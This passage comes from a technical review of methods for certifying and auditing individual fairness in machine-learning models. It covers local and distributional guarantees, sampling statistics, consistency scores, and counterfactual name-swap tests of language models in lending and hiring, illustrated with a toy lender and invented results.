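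| COMPAS (reoffending) | 90.9% → 100% | 30.9% → 75.6% |
| German Credit | 88.5% → 100% | 68.0% → 95.5% |
| Health | 64.1% → 99.8% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
| Law School | 25.6% → 51.1% | 11.6% → 28.9% |

Accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points in these tests, except on German Credit under the second rule, where it fell from 76% to 70%. The percentages for Law School are much lower because the researchers gave fairness less weight when training on that dataset.

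The model may treat a person fairly even if they have no certificate. The box around a person's encoded position usually contains positions that no similar person occupies, and the proof fails if the model gives any of these a different label. So each percentage is a lower bound on the share of the test set that the model treats fairly.

Everyone on a finite list can be certified, even under a rule that only a constant model could satisfy across the whole input space, because there may be nobody on the list close to the cut-off. The next applicant might be close to it. The lender can check new applicants as they arrive, since the computation took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds per person on average, depending on the dataset, but it can't promise in advance that they will be certified.

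### Distributional individual fairness

Distributional individual fairness extends the guarantee to people outside the list without covering every possible input. Wicker and colleagues define it as a limit on an average:

the maximum, over all populations P within distance γ of P₀, of the average of v(x) for x drawn from P, must not exceed a set limit.

P₀ is the observed population, and v(x) is the local violation at x for a fixed r. The distance between populations is a Wasserstein distance, the simplest version of which is the earthmover distance used in the comparison with demographic parity. At γ = 0, the definition covers only the average violation over the people observed. With a larger γ, it also covers populations that differ more from P₀, such as next year's applicants or those in another region.

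The limit γ applies to the average distance that people move, so some may move farther than γ if others stay put. Suppose everyone in the observed population has a violation of 0.1, but people 0.2 away from them have a violation of 0.5. If γ = 0.1, half the population can move 0.2 while the other half stays put, which raises the average violation from 0.1 to 0.3.

Finding the worst population exactly is NP-hard even for one person, so Wicker and colleagues compute bounds. A gradient search that moves people towards higher violations gives a lower bound. For the upper bound, they leave each person in place and increase r by the distance that person might have moved. They then apply interval bounds to the enlarged region and search for how to divide the total movement among people to get the largest average.

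The upper bound can be far too high. For the toy lender at r = 0.1, every applicant's violation is 0.40, so the average is 0.40 for any population. If γ is also 0.1, the method applies interval bounds to a region of size 0.2 and obtains an upper bound of 0.86.

Wicker and colleagues tested several training methods on census data, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. SenSR (2019) searches for similar people whom the model treats differently and trains on them. F-IBP penalises the interval bound for each person in the training data. U-DIF, the strictest method in the earlier comparison of group metrics, penalises the upper bound on the distributional violation. The table gives the results for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, with r = 0.05 and γ = 0.1.

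| Training method | Accuracy | Upper bound on average local violation | Upper bound on distributional violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.995 |
| F-IBP | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.130 |
| U-DIF | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.042 |

A network trained without the gender feature and with no fairness penalty had an accuracy of 82.0% and an upper bound of 1.000 on the distributional violation. That bound is uninformative because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

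These numbers are upper bounds on unfairness, so SenSR's true average violation could be close to 0.895 or far below it. F-IBP and U-DIF have an advantage in this comparison because they train the network to reduce the same kind of bound that the table reports. Part of their improvement may come from making networks easier to bound rather than fairer. Lower bounds for every method would help separate the two effects. In a separate test with a small network, the upper and lower bounds on the distributional violation differed by almost a factor of ten at γ = 0.2.

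Still, the low results are guarantees. U-DIF's 0.002 means the average violation among the 1,000 test people is at most 0.002. That bound allows two of them to have a violation of 1 if everyone else has 0, so an applicant who wants to know about her own decision still needs a local certificate.

The choice of γ matters too. Wicker and colleagues measured how much the populations of US states differ and found worst-case distances of 0.15 for the employment data and 0.4 for the health insurance data, so a guarantee at γ = 0.1 wouldn't cover a move between the most different states in either dataset.

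The main advantage over global methods is scale. Training for global fairness with mixed-integer programming can take 12 hours for a network with 32 hidden neurons, on a machine with several graphics processors. Wicker and colleagues trained networks with up to 4,096 neurons on a laptop in less than an hour each.

### Training a model to be fair by construction

Zhang and Sun start with a network that is already fair and try to keep it fair during training, so that they don't have to verify the finished model. They aim for a flip-only but global property, meaning that changing only the sensitive attribute should never change anyone's label.

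A fair starting point is easy to find. For example, a network with all its weights at zero gives everyone the same output, though it is hard to train. Zhang and Sun instead start with small random weights and use Fairify to check that the network is fair. Fairify certified the starting networks for all six datasets in 2.3 to 38.1 minutes.

During training, they use randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. Each time the algorithm processes a person's data, it keeps the true value of s with some probability and otherwise replaces it with another value. They choose the probability so that, on average, the updates that would make the network depend on s cancel out.

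For example, suppose the toy lender's weight on s starts at 0 and the two values of s are coded as −1 and +1. If a coin toss decides which value the algorithm uses, each person is equally likely to push the weight up or down, so the expected change is 0.

Every person in the test data passed the flip test, for all nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. With ordinary training, the reported pass rate ranged from 25.6% to 96.8%. Accuracy fell by no more than half a percentage point in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, COMPAS, it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took about two minutes, 2% longer than ordinary training, while the method by Ruoss and colleagues took about four times as long.

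For Law School, Zhang and Sun report that 25.6% of people pass the flip test with ordinary training and 51.1% with the method by Ruoss and colleagues. Ruoss and colleagues had certified exactly the same percentages. If the figures come from that certification, they are lower bounds, and the real pass rates could be much higher.

The guarantee itself has a more serious problem. Zhang and Sun present it as a formal proof for every input, but their central theorem is about the expected update, and its proof relies on an approximation for small updates. Each actual training batch is random. With 64 people in a batch, 64 coin tosses split evenly only about 10% of the time, so the weight on s will usually move a little.

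A tiny change in a weight is enough to break the global property. If the toy lender's weight on s ended up at −0.0001, with s coded as 0 or 1, about one applicant in 25,000 would fail the flip test. The census test set has only 6,512 people, so it would probably contain no such case. The perfect test results are therefore compatible with a small global violation, and the obvious way to check would be to run a verifier on the trained networks.

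The simplest alternative is to remove the sensitive attribute from the inputs, which guarantees that changing only that attribute never changes the prediction. Zhang and Sun don't include this option in their comparison. Neither approach limits how differently the model treats people who also differ slightly in income or credit history, and neither prevents discrimination through proxies.

### Scope, cost and gaps

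| Guarantee | Scope | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate at one input | Everyone within a stated distance of one person | From two forward passes to exponential time | Everyone farther away |
| List of people (Ruoss and colleagues) | Everyone similar to each certified person | 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person on average | People not on the list, and those on it without a certificate |
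| Distributional (Wicker and colleagues) | The average violation in the observed population and those close to it | Less than an hour of training on a laptop for up to 4,096 neurons | Individuals with a violation far above the average |
| Search over pairs (John and colleagues) | All similar pairs, for linear and some curved models | Exponential in the worst case for linear models; may never finish for curved ones | Neural networks |
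| Mixed-integer programming (Benussi and colleagues) | The largest difference in score between any two similar people | Exponential in the worst case; stopped after 180 seconds in the experiments | Different labels for people close to the cut-off |
| Fairify (Biswas and Rajan) | Flips at every input | 30 to 60 minutes per network, often without a complete answer | Undecided boxes, and neighbours who differ in ordinary features unless the user relaxes the query |
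| FairQuant (Kim and colleagues) | Flips in a certified share of the input space | Often seconds | Undecided inputs, and neighbours who differ in ordinary features |
| Readable conditions (Calzavara and colleagues) | Flips for everyone who meets a stated condition, in tree-based models | Grows with the length of the conditions; the user can stop early | People who meet none of the conditions found |
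| Fair by construction (Zhang and Sun) | Flips at every input, but only in expectation and for small updates | About 2% more training time | Small random drift, and neighbours who differ in ordinary features |

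## Summarising results over many people

When nobody can certify a model for every possible input, an auditor can still test it at each of many people's inputs and estimate how often it fails. The meaning of that estimate depends on which people she tests and which statistic she reports.

### Whom to sample

The simplest statistic is the failure rate, the share of people for whom changing the sensitive attribute changes the decision. *Fairness Testing*, the paper that introduced Themis, estimates it by sampling uniformly at random from all valid inputs. The result can differ from the rate among applicants. For the toy lender, the rate was 6.25% over all valid inputs and about 12% among applicants.

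The paper also proves that, over the full input space, the gap between groups' approval rates can't exceed the failure rate. In that space, every group contains the same combinations of other features, so approval rates can differ only where a flip changes the decision. Real groups differ in their other features, so this limit may not hold for them. Among the ten applicants in the earlier example, the lender without the s term has a failure rate of 0 but a gap of 40 percentage points.

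An auditor who wants to describe a lender's applicants should therefore sample them at random. Themis can also run on a list of real inputs, but then it reports no confidence level, because the accuracy of the result depends on the list. *Fairness Testing* also warns that restricting a test to real-world inputs can hide discrimination. For example, a model may discriminate against a kind of person who hasn't applied yet. If next year's applicants may differ from this year's, the auditor needs a distributional guarantee or a new sample.

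### What a mean hides

The table summarises the toy lender's results for all applicants, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. People who fail the flip test count as having a radius of 0.

| Statistic | With the s term | Without the s term |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the flip test | 12% | 0% |
| Mean radius | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10th percentile of the radius | 0 | 0.13 |
| Smallest radius | 0 | 0 |

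A mean radius of 0.67 hides the fact that 12% of applicants would get a different decision if s changed, because people far from the cut-off have large radii and pull the mean up. If the auditor treats people who fail the flip test as having no radius and leaves them out, the mean rises to 0.75 and the discrimination is even harder to see.

The 10th percentile shows the failures here only because more than 10% of applicants fail. If the s term were −0.05s, about 2% would fail and the 10th percentile would be 0.10, not far below the 0.13 for a lender that ignores s. The smallest radius doesn't help, because any useful classifier has some people very close to its cut-off.

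Mean violations have the same weakness, as we saw with the distributional guarantees. The auditor should report the failure rate first and give any mean together with the share of people whose violation exceeds a stated limit. She can also report the largest violation she found, which is a lower bound on the largest in the population.

### How many people to test

Suppose the auditor runs a flip test on n random applicants and nobody fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, the chance is 4.9%, so at 95% confidence she can rule out failure rates above about 1%. In general the limit is about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 people.

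The limit is much looser for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of its members, and finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. An auditor who wants the 1% limit for that group has to draw 300 people from it.

When some people do fail, Themis calculates the margin of error as

z√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is now the failure rate in the sample and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 120 failures among 1,000 people, the estimate is 12%, give or take 2 percentage points. The formula breaks down when there are no failures, because the margin is then 0 however few people the auditor tested. Themis's algorithm, as printed, would stop as soon as it reached its minimum sample size. The 3/n limit is the right one to use in that case.

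For the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the violation in a predicted probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient sample size:

n = ln(2/α)/(2t²),

where t is the margin of error and α is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With both at 0.05, n is 738. Halving the margin to 0.025 raises it to 2,952. The radius has no upper limit, so the auditor must first cap it, for example by counting every radius above 1 as 1. Wicker and colleagues use a related result, Chernoff's inequality, to limit the error from relying on a finite sample in their distributional guarantees.

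Bounding a low percentile of the radius takes fewer people. If the auditor computes the radius for 59 randomly chosen applicants, she can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the population have a radius no smaller than the smallest one she found. This is because the chance that all 59 come from the top 95% of radii is 4.8%.

All these figures assume that each test gives the right answer. A flip test does, but a search for counterexamples can miss some. If searches around 300 people find no counterexamples, the 1% limit applies only to failures that the search can find. With certificates, the auditor can count every undecided case as a failure, which gives a valid upper limit on the failure rate, though it may be very high.

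### Searches that look for failures

Random testing is a slow way to collect as many failures as possible. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, describe Aequitas, which first samples the input space uniformly. It then changes an ordinary feature of each failure it found by a small step, typically 1 up or down, because the model is likely to fail on similar people too. Two refined versions learn which steps and features lead to failures and choose those more often. Up to 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

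That 70% measures how well the search works, not the share of people the model discriminates against. With the toy lender, applicant B is well inside the region where people fail the flip test. Raising or lowering either her income or her credit history by 0.1 produces four new people, and all four fail. The hit rate for these steps is 100%, although only 12% of applicants fail.

Udeshi and colleagues estimate the failure rate separately, using only uniform samples. They average the share of failures over repeated samples of 1,000 inputs, and in their example the average settles after 400 repeats. They state that the uniform stage will very probably find a discriminatory input if one exists. This holds in their illustration, where 1% of inputs are discriminatory, because a sample of 1,000 would almost always include at least one. If only one input in 100,000 were discriminatory, a sample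 of that size would include none 99% of the time.

Researchers still judge newer tools mainly by the discriminatory inputs they find. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) describes the goal as finding as many unique discriminatory inputs as possible, and *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) compares search algorithms partly by how many they find and how quickly they find the first. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such methods typically report that discriminatory inputs exist without testing whether differences between groups are statistically significant.

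*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) shows that the number of discriminatory inputs found can be a poor measure of a model's fairness, because it depends on the tool used to find them. The paper's tool, BoxQTE, finds the regions where a tree-based model discriminates and then samples from them. One credit model had a near-perfect fairness score of 0.9996, yet BoxQTE found 999,987 discriminatory inputs for it in 31.7 seconds. The best competing tool found at most 1,930 in an hour for the same model.

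Some recent work separates the two questions. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) searches for counterexamples at single inputs and separately reports the percentage of discriminatory cases within the dataset. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the sensitive attribute of every record in a real dataset, which gives a rate for that dataset. It also uses search tools such as ExpGA and LIMI, and any cases found by search have to be left out of the rate.

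Directed searches are more useful for repairing a model than for describing it. Udeshi and colleagues added the inputs their search found to the training data, and this reduced the share of discriminatory inputs by up to 94% for some decision trees.

### Comparing people with their real neighbours

A consistency score compares people within a dataset, so the auditor needs only their features and the model's outputs, and doesn't have to run the model on anyone new. Zemel and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2013. As *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) explains, it finds each person's k nearest neighbours by Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps in all the features. It then compares labels:

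consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ|.

Here ŷ is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, i runs over all n people, and j runs over person i's k neighbours. A score of 1 means everyone gets the same label as all their neighbours.

For the ten applicants, we set k = 1 and measure distance by m, the part of the score that comes from income and credit history. With the s term in the score, consistency is 0.6, because each of the four people who fail the flip test has a neighbour with the same m, the other value of s and the opposite decision. Without the s term, consistency is 1. Consistency works well here because the dataset happens to contain these counterparts.

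Published scores may not be comparable. The open-source toolkit AIF360 now documents the formula above, with five neighbours as the default, but an older page of its documentation gives a formula that adds up the neighbours' labels instead of averaging them. For a model that approves everyone, the current formula gives 1 and the older one gives 0.2.

*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* reports a concern from Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu's *Beyond Consistency* (2025) that averaging can obscure unfairness to individuals. Waller and colleagues score each person separately by the share of their neighbours who get the same label. They then calculate the share of people who score at or above a threshold, such as 0.5. They also calculate the mean score after setting every score below the threshold to 0.

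Suppose each person has ten neighbours. In one model, everyone scores 0.8. In another, 80% of people score 0.9 and 20% score 0.4. Both models have a mean score of 0.8. However, the share of people above the threshold is 100% in the first and 80% in the second, and the adjusted mean is 0.80 in the first and 0.72 in the second.

### Zhao and Ng's weighted score

The inconsistency score by Zhao and Ng uses predicted probabilities or other numerical outputs, and a fixed distance r in place of a fixed number of neighbours:

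inconsistencyᵢ = |f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)|.

The weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each person i and are proportional to exp(−g × d(xᵢ, xⱼ)²), where g is a constant, for people within distance r of i. Everyone else gets a weight of 0. In the main experiments r is 5 and g is 0.001, so the farthest permitted neighbour gets 97.5% of the weight of someone at distance 0. This is close to a plain average of everyone within r.

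Zhao and Ng prove that local pairwise fairness limits the score. If a person's prediction differs from each neighbour's by at most c times the distance between them, her score is at most c × r. Since the weights add up to 1, the gap between her prediction and the average is a weighted average of her gaps with each neighbour. None of those gaps is larger than c × r, so their average can't be either. By the same argument, her score can't exceed the violation v at the same r, so a certificate for v also limits the score.

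The converse fails because gaps in opposite directions cancel, as in the earlier example with two neighbours. They can also cancel for everyone at once. If predictions rise steadily with income, and everyone has as many richer neighbours as poorer ones at matching distances, every score is about 0 however steep the rise is.

Zhao and Ng also used the score as a training penalty. On the Adult income data, an earlier training method called SenSeI left 19.4% of people with a score above 0.005 and had a balanced accuracy of 71.0%. One version of the new penalty left 18.1% above that limit and had a balanced accuracy of 73.7%. But a standard penalty on differences between pairs of neighbours did almost as well, at 18.0% and 73.5%.

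The table shows what happened as this version of the penalty rose from zero to its strongest setting.

| Dataset | Mean inconsistency score | Mean difference between pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.075 → 0.014 | 0.262 → 0.197 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.100 → 0.0002 | 0.280 → 0.089 |

Zhao and Ng take the fall in pairwise differences as independent support for their method, and it does provide some. But on Adult the pairwise difference fell by only 25%, while the score fell by 81%. On COMPAS the score fell almost to zero, yet neighbours' predictions still differed by 0.089 on average. An auditor who reports the score should therefore also report the pairwise difference, because its terms can't cancel each other out.

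In another experiment, protecting the people with the worst scores made a salary model less accurate. When the penalty targeted the mean score, 7.55% of people had a score above 0.05. When it targeted an approximation of the largest score, only 1.25% did, but the mean error in predicted salary rose from 8,237 to 10,945.

The weighted score and Waller and colleagues' score can also disagree about which people the model treats inconsistently. For the models without a penalty, the rank correlation between the weighted score and Waller and colleagues' score with five neighbours was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS. Because labels can agree while probabilities differ a great deal, one person in the Adult data had the same label as all five neighbours but a weighted inconsistency higher than 99.7% of people's.

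Another person had the opposite label from all five neighbours but almost the lowest weighted inconsistency in the data. Zhao and Ng attribute such cases to predictions that are close together but on opposite sides of the cut-off. That seems unlikely here, because this person's predicted probability was 0.038, far from the usual cut-off of 0.5. Predictions in the wider neighbourhood may have happened to average about 0.04, or the person may have had no neighbours within r.

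### People without neighbours

Zhao and Ng count each person as one of her own neighbours so that the average always exists. As a result, someone with no other neighbours gets a perfect 0, and someone with only one other neighbour gets about half the score she would otherwise have. For example, if her prediction is 0.9 and the neighbour's is 0.3, the average is about 0.6 and her score is about 0.3.

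In the main experiments, 1.5% of people in the Adult test data and 0.3% in COMPAS had no neighbours. In WHAS, a small medical dataset, 25% or 27% had none, depending on the type of model. People without neighbours automatically score 0, so if they make up a quarter of the data, an overall failure rate of 15% means a rate of 20% among those with neighbours. Zhao and Ng sensibly report the share of people with neighbours and a separate failure rate for them.

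Increasing r gives more people neighbours but makes the neighbours less similar. When Zhao and Ng increased r from about 4.7 to 6.8 on Adult, the share of people without neighbours in the training data fell from 2.9% to 0.4%, while the mean score on the test data rose from 0.15 to 0.22 for one version of the method. Using a fixed number of neighbours doesn't solve the problem, because a person with unusual features is then compared with people who may be very different from her.

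The score also depends on the reference population. Suppose an applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 0.4 and her neighbours' average is also 0.4. If the lender later attracts stronger applicants and her neighbours' average increases to 0.6, her score rises from 0 to 0.2 although neither she nor the model has changed. Zhao and Ng suggest comparing each person with a fixed reference population for decisions about one person at a time.

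Even a fixed population may lack the people needed for a useful comparison. If everybody close to applicant B also has s = 1, the toy lender deducts 0.3 from all of them and her prediction looks perfectly consistent. The flip test would reveal the deduction because it doesn't need a real person with s = 0.

### Comparing groups by their radii

It is tempting to compare the mean radius of two groups and conclude that the model treats the group with the smaller mean less fairly. The ten applicants show why this is wrong. Without the s term, each person's radius is simply the distance of m from 0:

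| Group | Radii of refused applicants | Radii of approved applicants | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.20 |
| s = 1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.28 |

The means are 0.20 and 0.28, although this lender ignores s. They differ because the groups' members lie at different distances from the cut-off. The mean also combines approvals and refusals, although a large radius makes an approval more secure but puts a refused applicant further from a loan.

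The flip test avoids the first problem because nobody in either group fails it. For the lender with the s term, though, the failure rate can still be misleading. It is 40% in each group, but the s term harms only the two people who fail and have s = 1.

Ben-David and colleagues adapt individual measures of unfairness to compare groups in this way. They look at how the harm is distributed while keeping the evidence for each person. If we count only people whose own decision is worse than their counterpart's, the lender with the s term harms 40% of the s = 1 group and nobody in the s = 0 group.

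## Testing a language model at one prompt

A lender can also describe an applicant in words and ask a language model whether to approve the loan. A tester can still run the flip test by changing the applicant's name, or another sign of the sensitive attribute, and comparing the answers. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such pairwise comparisons suit language models because group-level fairness is hard to interpret when a model depends on context.

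Distance is harder to adapt to prompts. Changing "has repaid" to "has not repaid" adds one word and ought to change the decision, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. The tester therefore creates a prompt's neighbours by making edits that shouldn't affect the decision, and treats the edited versions as being at distance 0 from the original.

The certificates for small networks don't work for language models either. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, point out that the bounds become too loose to be conclusive in larger models. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so a single pair of answers is weak evidence.

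### Comparing chances of approval

The Lipschitz condition suits this randomness because it compares chances of approval. If two versions of a prompt are at distance 0 from each other, any difference between their chances violates the condition.

Suppose a lender asks a language model to decide applicant B's loan request. The model approves the request in 60% of runs when her name is Emily and in 44% when it is Lakisha, with everything else the same. The violation is then at least 0.16. If the tester runs each version once, the two answers differ 51% of the time. Two runs of the Emily version differ almost as often, 48% of the time.

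Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, give the general formula for a yes-or-no decision:

expected flip rate = average self-disagreement + (difference in chances)².

Self-disagreement is how often two runs of the same version differ, which is 2p(1 − p) if the chance of approval is p. It averages 0.486 for Emily and Lakisha, and adding the square of the difference in their chances of approval, 0.16², gives the flip rate of 0.512. Because the difference is squared, even a large one can leave the flip rate barely above the model's self-disagreement.

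A high flip rate can also come mostly from self-disagreement. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.88% of its judgements after a counterfactual edit and 9.00% in the baseline. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 5.41% after an edit and 1.33% in the baseline, so the edits affected its judgements more than DeepSeek-R1's.

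How often a model disagrees with itself on average doesn't show how stable it is at one prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and recorded six decisions per case. On average, two runs of the same case disagreed on a decision 8.7% of the time. But 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision came out the same in all ten runs, so all the disagreement was in the other 21.

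The tester therefore needs many runs of each version. With n runs each, the standard error of the difference between the two approval rates is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

| Runs of each version | Observed gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 points | 9.9 points | 1.6 | −3 to 35 points |
| 400 | 16 points | 3.5 points | 4.6 | 9 to 23 points |

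With 50 runs of each version, the result is compatible with no difference, but with 400, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The tester needs about 150 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size, and about 1,570 to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 5 percentage points around an approval rate of 50%.

With some models, the tester can read the probability of "yes" directly, which avoids repeated sampling when the whole answer is one word. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues recommend comparing these probabilities. But providers of closed models such as Claude don't reveal them, and the probabilities mean little for long answers.

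Setting the model's temperature to 0, so that it always picks the most likely next word, isn't a good substitute. For one-word answers, Emily would always get the loan and Lakisha never would, because their chances lie on either side of 50%. If the chances were 95% and 79%, both would always get it, even though the gap would still be 16 points. The setting also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues found no differences between repeated answers from three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but the answers from a model on an outside company's servers still differed in 22 of 960 comparisons.

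The tester should use whatever settings the lender uses. If the lender takes the majority answer from five runs, for example, the chances become 68% for Emily and 39% for Lakisha, and the gap grows from 16 points to 29.

### A test with control edits

Even a reliable gap between a language model's outputs for two names doesn't prove that race caused it, because the model may react to any change in the text. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

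Measuring self-disagreement doesn't solve this problem. In another of their experiments, which changed either the patient's gender or the style of writing, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between runs of the same prompt. Twelve of those 14 were no larger than the effects of paraphrasing. A test at one prompt therefore needs control edits as well as repeated runs:

1. Fix the full prompt, the model version and the settings. Write down the planned edits and the number of runs before seeing any results.
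2. Change only the signal of the sensitive attribute. Use several names for each group, and change matching details such as email addresses.
3. Add control edits that shouldn't matter. Include a second batch of runs of the original prompt and some paraphrases that change about as much text as the name does.
4. Run every version the same number of times, in separate sessions and in random order. Random order prevents a change in the provider's system from affecting only one version.
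5. Compare the approval rates between groups, and compare that gap with the effects of the control edits.

On one of the medical questions Yang and colleagues tested, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed text rose from 5% to 60%. A heavy paraphrase would therefore make the effect of a name look small by comparison. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the test too cautious.

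Here is an invented set of results for applicant B:

| Version | Approvals in 400 runs |
|---|---|
| Emily | 240 (60%) |
| Emily, second batch | 232 (58%) |
| Emily, one sentence reworded | 248 (62%) |
| Allison | 236 (59%) |
| Lakisha | 176 (44%) |
| Tamika | 184 (46%) |

The control edits change the rate by at most 2 points, while the two names associated with Black women lower it by 14 and 16. This is good evidence that the model responds to something those names share, but two names per group are too few to be sure. If names affected approval for reasons unrelated to race, both names from a given group would still rank below both from the other one time in six. With five names per group, the chance that all five would rank below the other five is 1 in 252.

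When a tester compares several names, the gap between the highest and lowest results tends to be larger than the gap between two runs, even if names have no effect. *AgentFairBench* calculates that with six groups the gap is about 2.25 times as large on average, if the noise follows a bell curve. The tester should therefore compare the range across six names with the range across six batches of the same name.

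Suppose instead that the reworded Emily version got only 45%. The tester could no longer attribute the gap to race, but two applicants with the same finances would still have different chances because one phrased a sentence differently. Under a metric that ignores phrasing, this violates local individual fairness as much as the name effect does.

### Hiring and lending studies

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether realistic details change the result of a name test. They took real information technology CVs, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With simple prompts, four open models had racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points.

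The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these three for a short explanation before the answer removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models are from 2024 and 2025, but a result for a simplified prompt may still not apply to the prompt an employer uses.

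In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and asked the models for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

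Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, on which the older models also looked nearly unbiased, so their result doesn't refute Karvonen and Marks. The newer models may be fairer, but a valid comparison would require testing them on the longer prompts.

There is less evidence on lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that gave GPT-4 Turbo 6,000 mortgage applications, derived from 1,000 real records, and found racial disparities. That experiment stated the applicant's race outright, whereas real applications more often reveal it through proxies. The 2026 paper compares the reasons for refusal as well as the decisions. Comparing reasons is a useful addition to a test at one prompt, because a model could refuse both versions of an application but give one applicant a reason that is harder to address.

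### Averages and individual prompts

An average gap of 2 percentage points could mean that every applicant's chance of approval changes by 2 points, or that 2% of applicants go from certain approval to certain refusal. A test at one prompt would easily detect a change from certain approval to certain refusal if the prompt described an affected applicant. It would almost never detect a 2-point change, because detecting one with 80% probability when the approval rate is near 50% takes about 9,800 runs of each version of the prompt.

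Conversely, large effects at individual prompts can cancel out in the average. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black ones.

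These averages understate how often the two candidates in a pair received different decisions. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave different decisions in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. These figures imply that only the Black candidate succeeded in about 2,180 pairs and only the white candidate in about 1,460. GPT-5.4-mini had an average gap of 0.14 points, or about 34 pairs, but it gave different decisions in at least 547 pairs, as did every other model from 2024 or later.

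Race may not explain all of these cases. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as deterministic, but outside servers can still return different answers to the same prompt. A model may also react to a particular name for reasons other than race. A tester would have to rerun a pair with more names and control edits to show that the applicant lost an interview because of race.

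Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name and pronouns, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points overall. Some of these decisions may have changed by chance. The model accepted one CV from "Tamika Williams" but rejected the same CV from "Todd Baker". It listed the candidate's military and government background as a concern both times, but gave it as a reason to reject only once. None of the explanations for the 63 CVs mentioned race or gender, so reading a model's explanation can't replace testing the same CV with a different name and pronouns.

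An edit may also have an average effect without changing many answers. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse") by about 0.5. But the model was so confident about most biographies that this changed few answers. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases.

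The same shift would reduce a 60% chance to 48%, but a 99.9% chance only to about 99.8%. A tester who can choose only a few prompts should therefore include borderline ones.

### How prompt tests can mislead

A name can suggest class, age or nationality as well as race and sex, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely signals only one attribute. When the names in AgentFairBench were checked, the intended race was almost always clear, but perceived social class closely tracked race. Adding names from the same racial group with different class associations can help separate the effects of race and class. The distinction matters for a claim of racial discrimination, but an applicant who loses a loan because of her name has a reasonable complaint either way.

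Different signals of the same attribute can also give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that signals varied greatly in how often they led a model to infer that the user was Black. A prompt without a signal isn't necessarily neutral. Without one, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 inferred that nearly all users were white, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". A tester who compares a Black-associated name with no name may therefore be comparing how the model treats users it infers are Black and users it infers are white.

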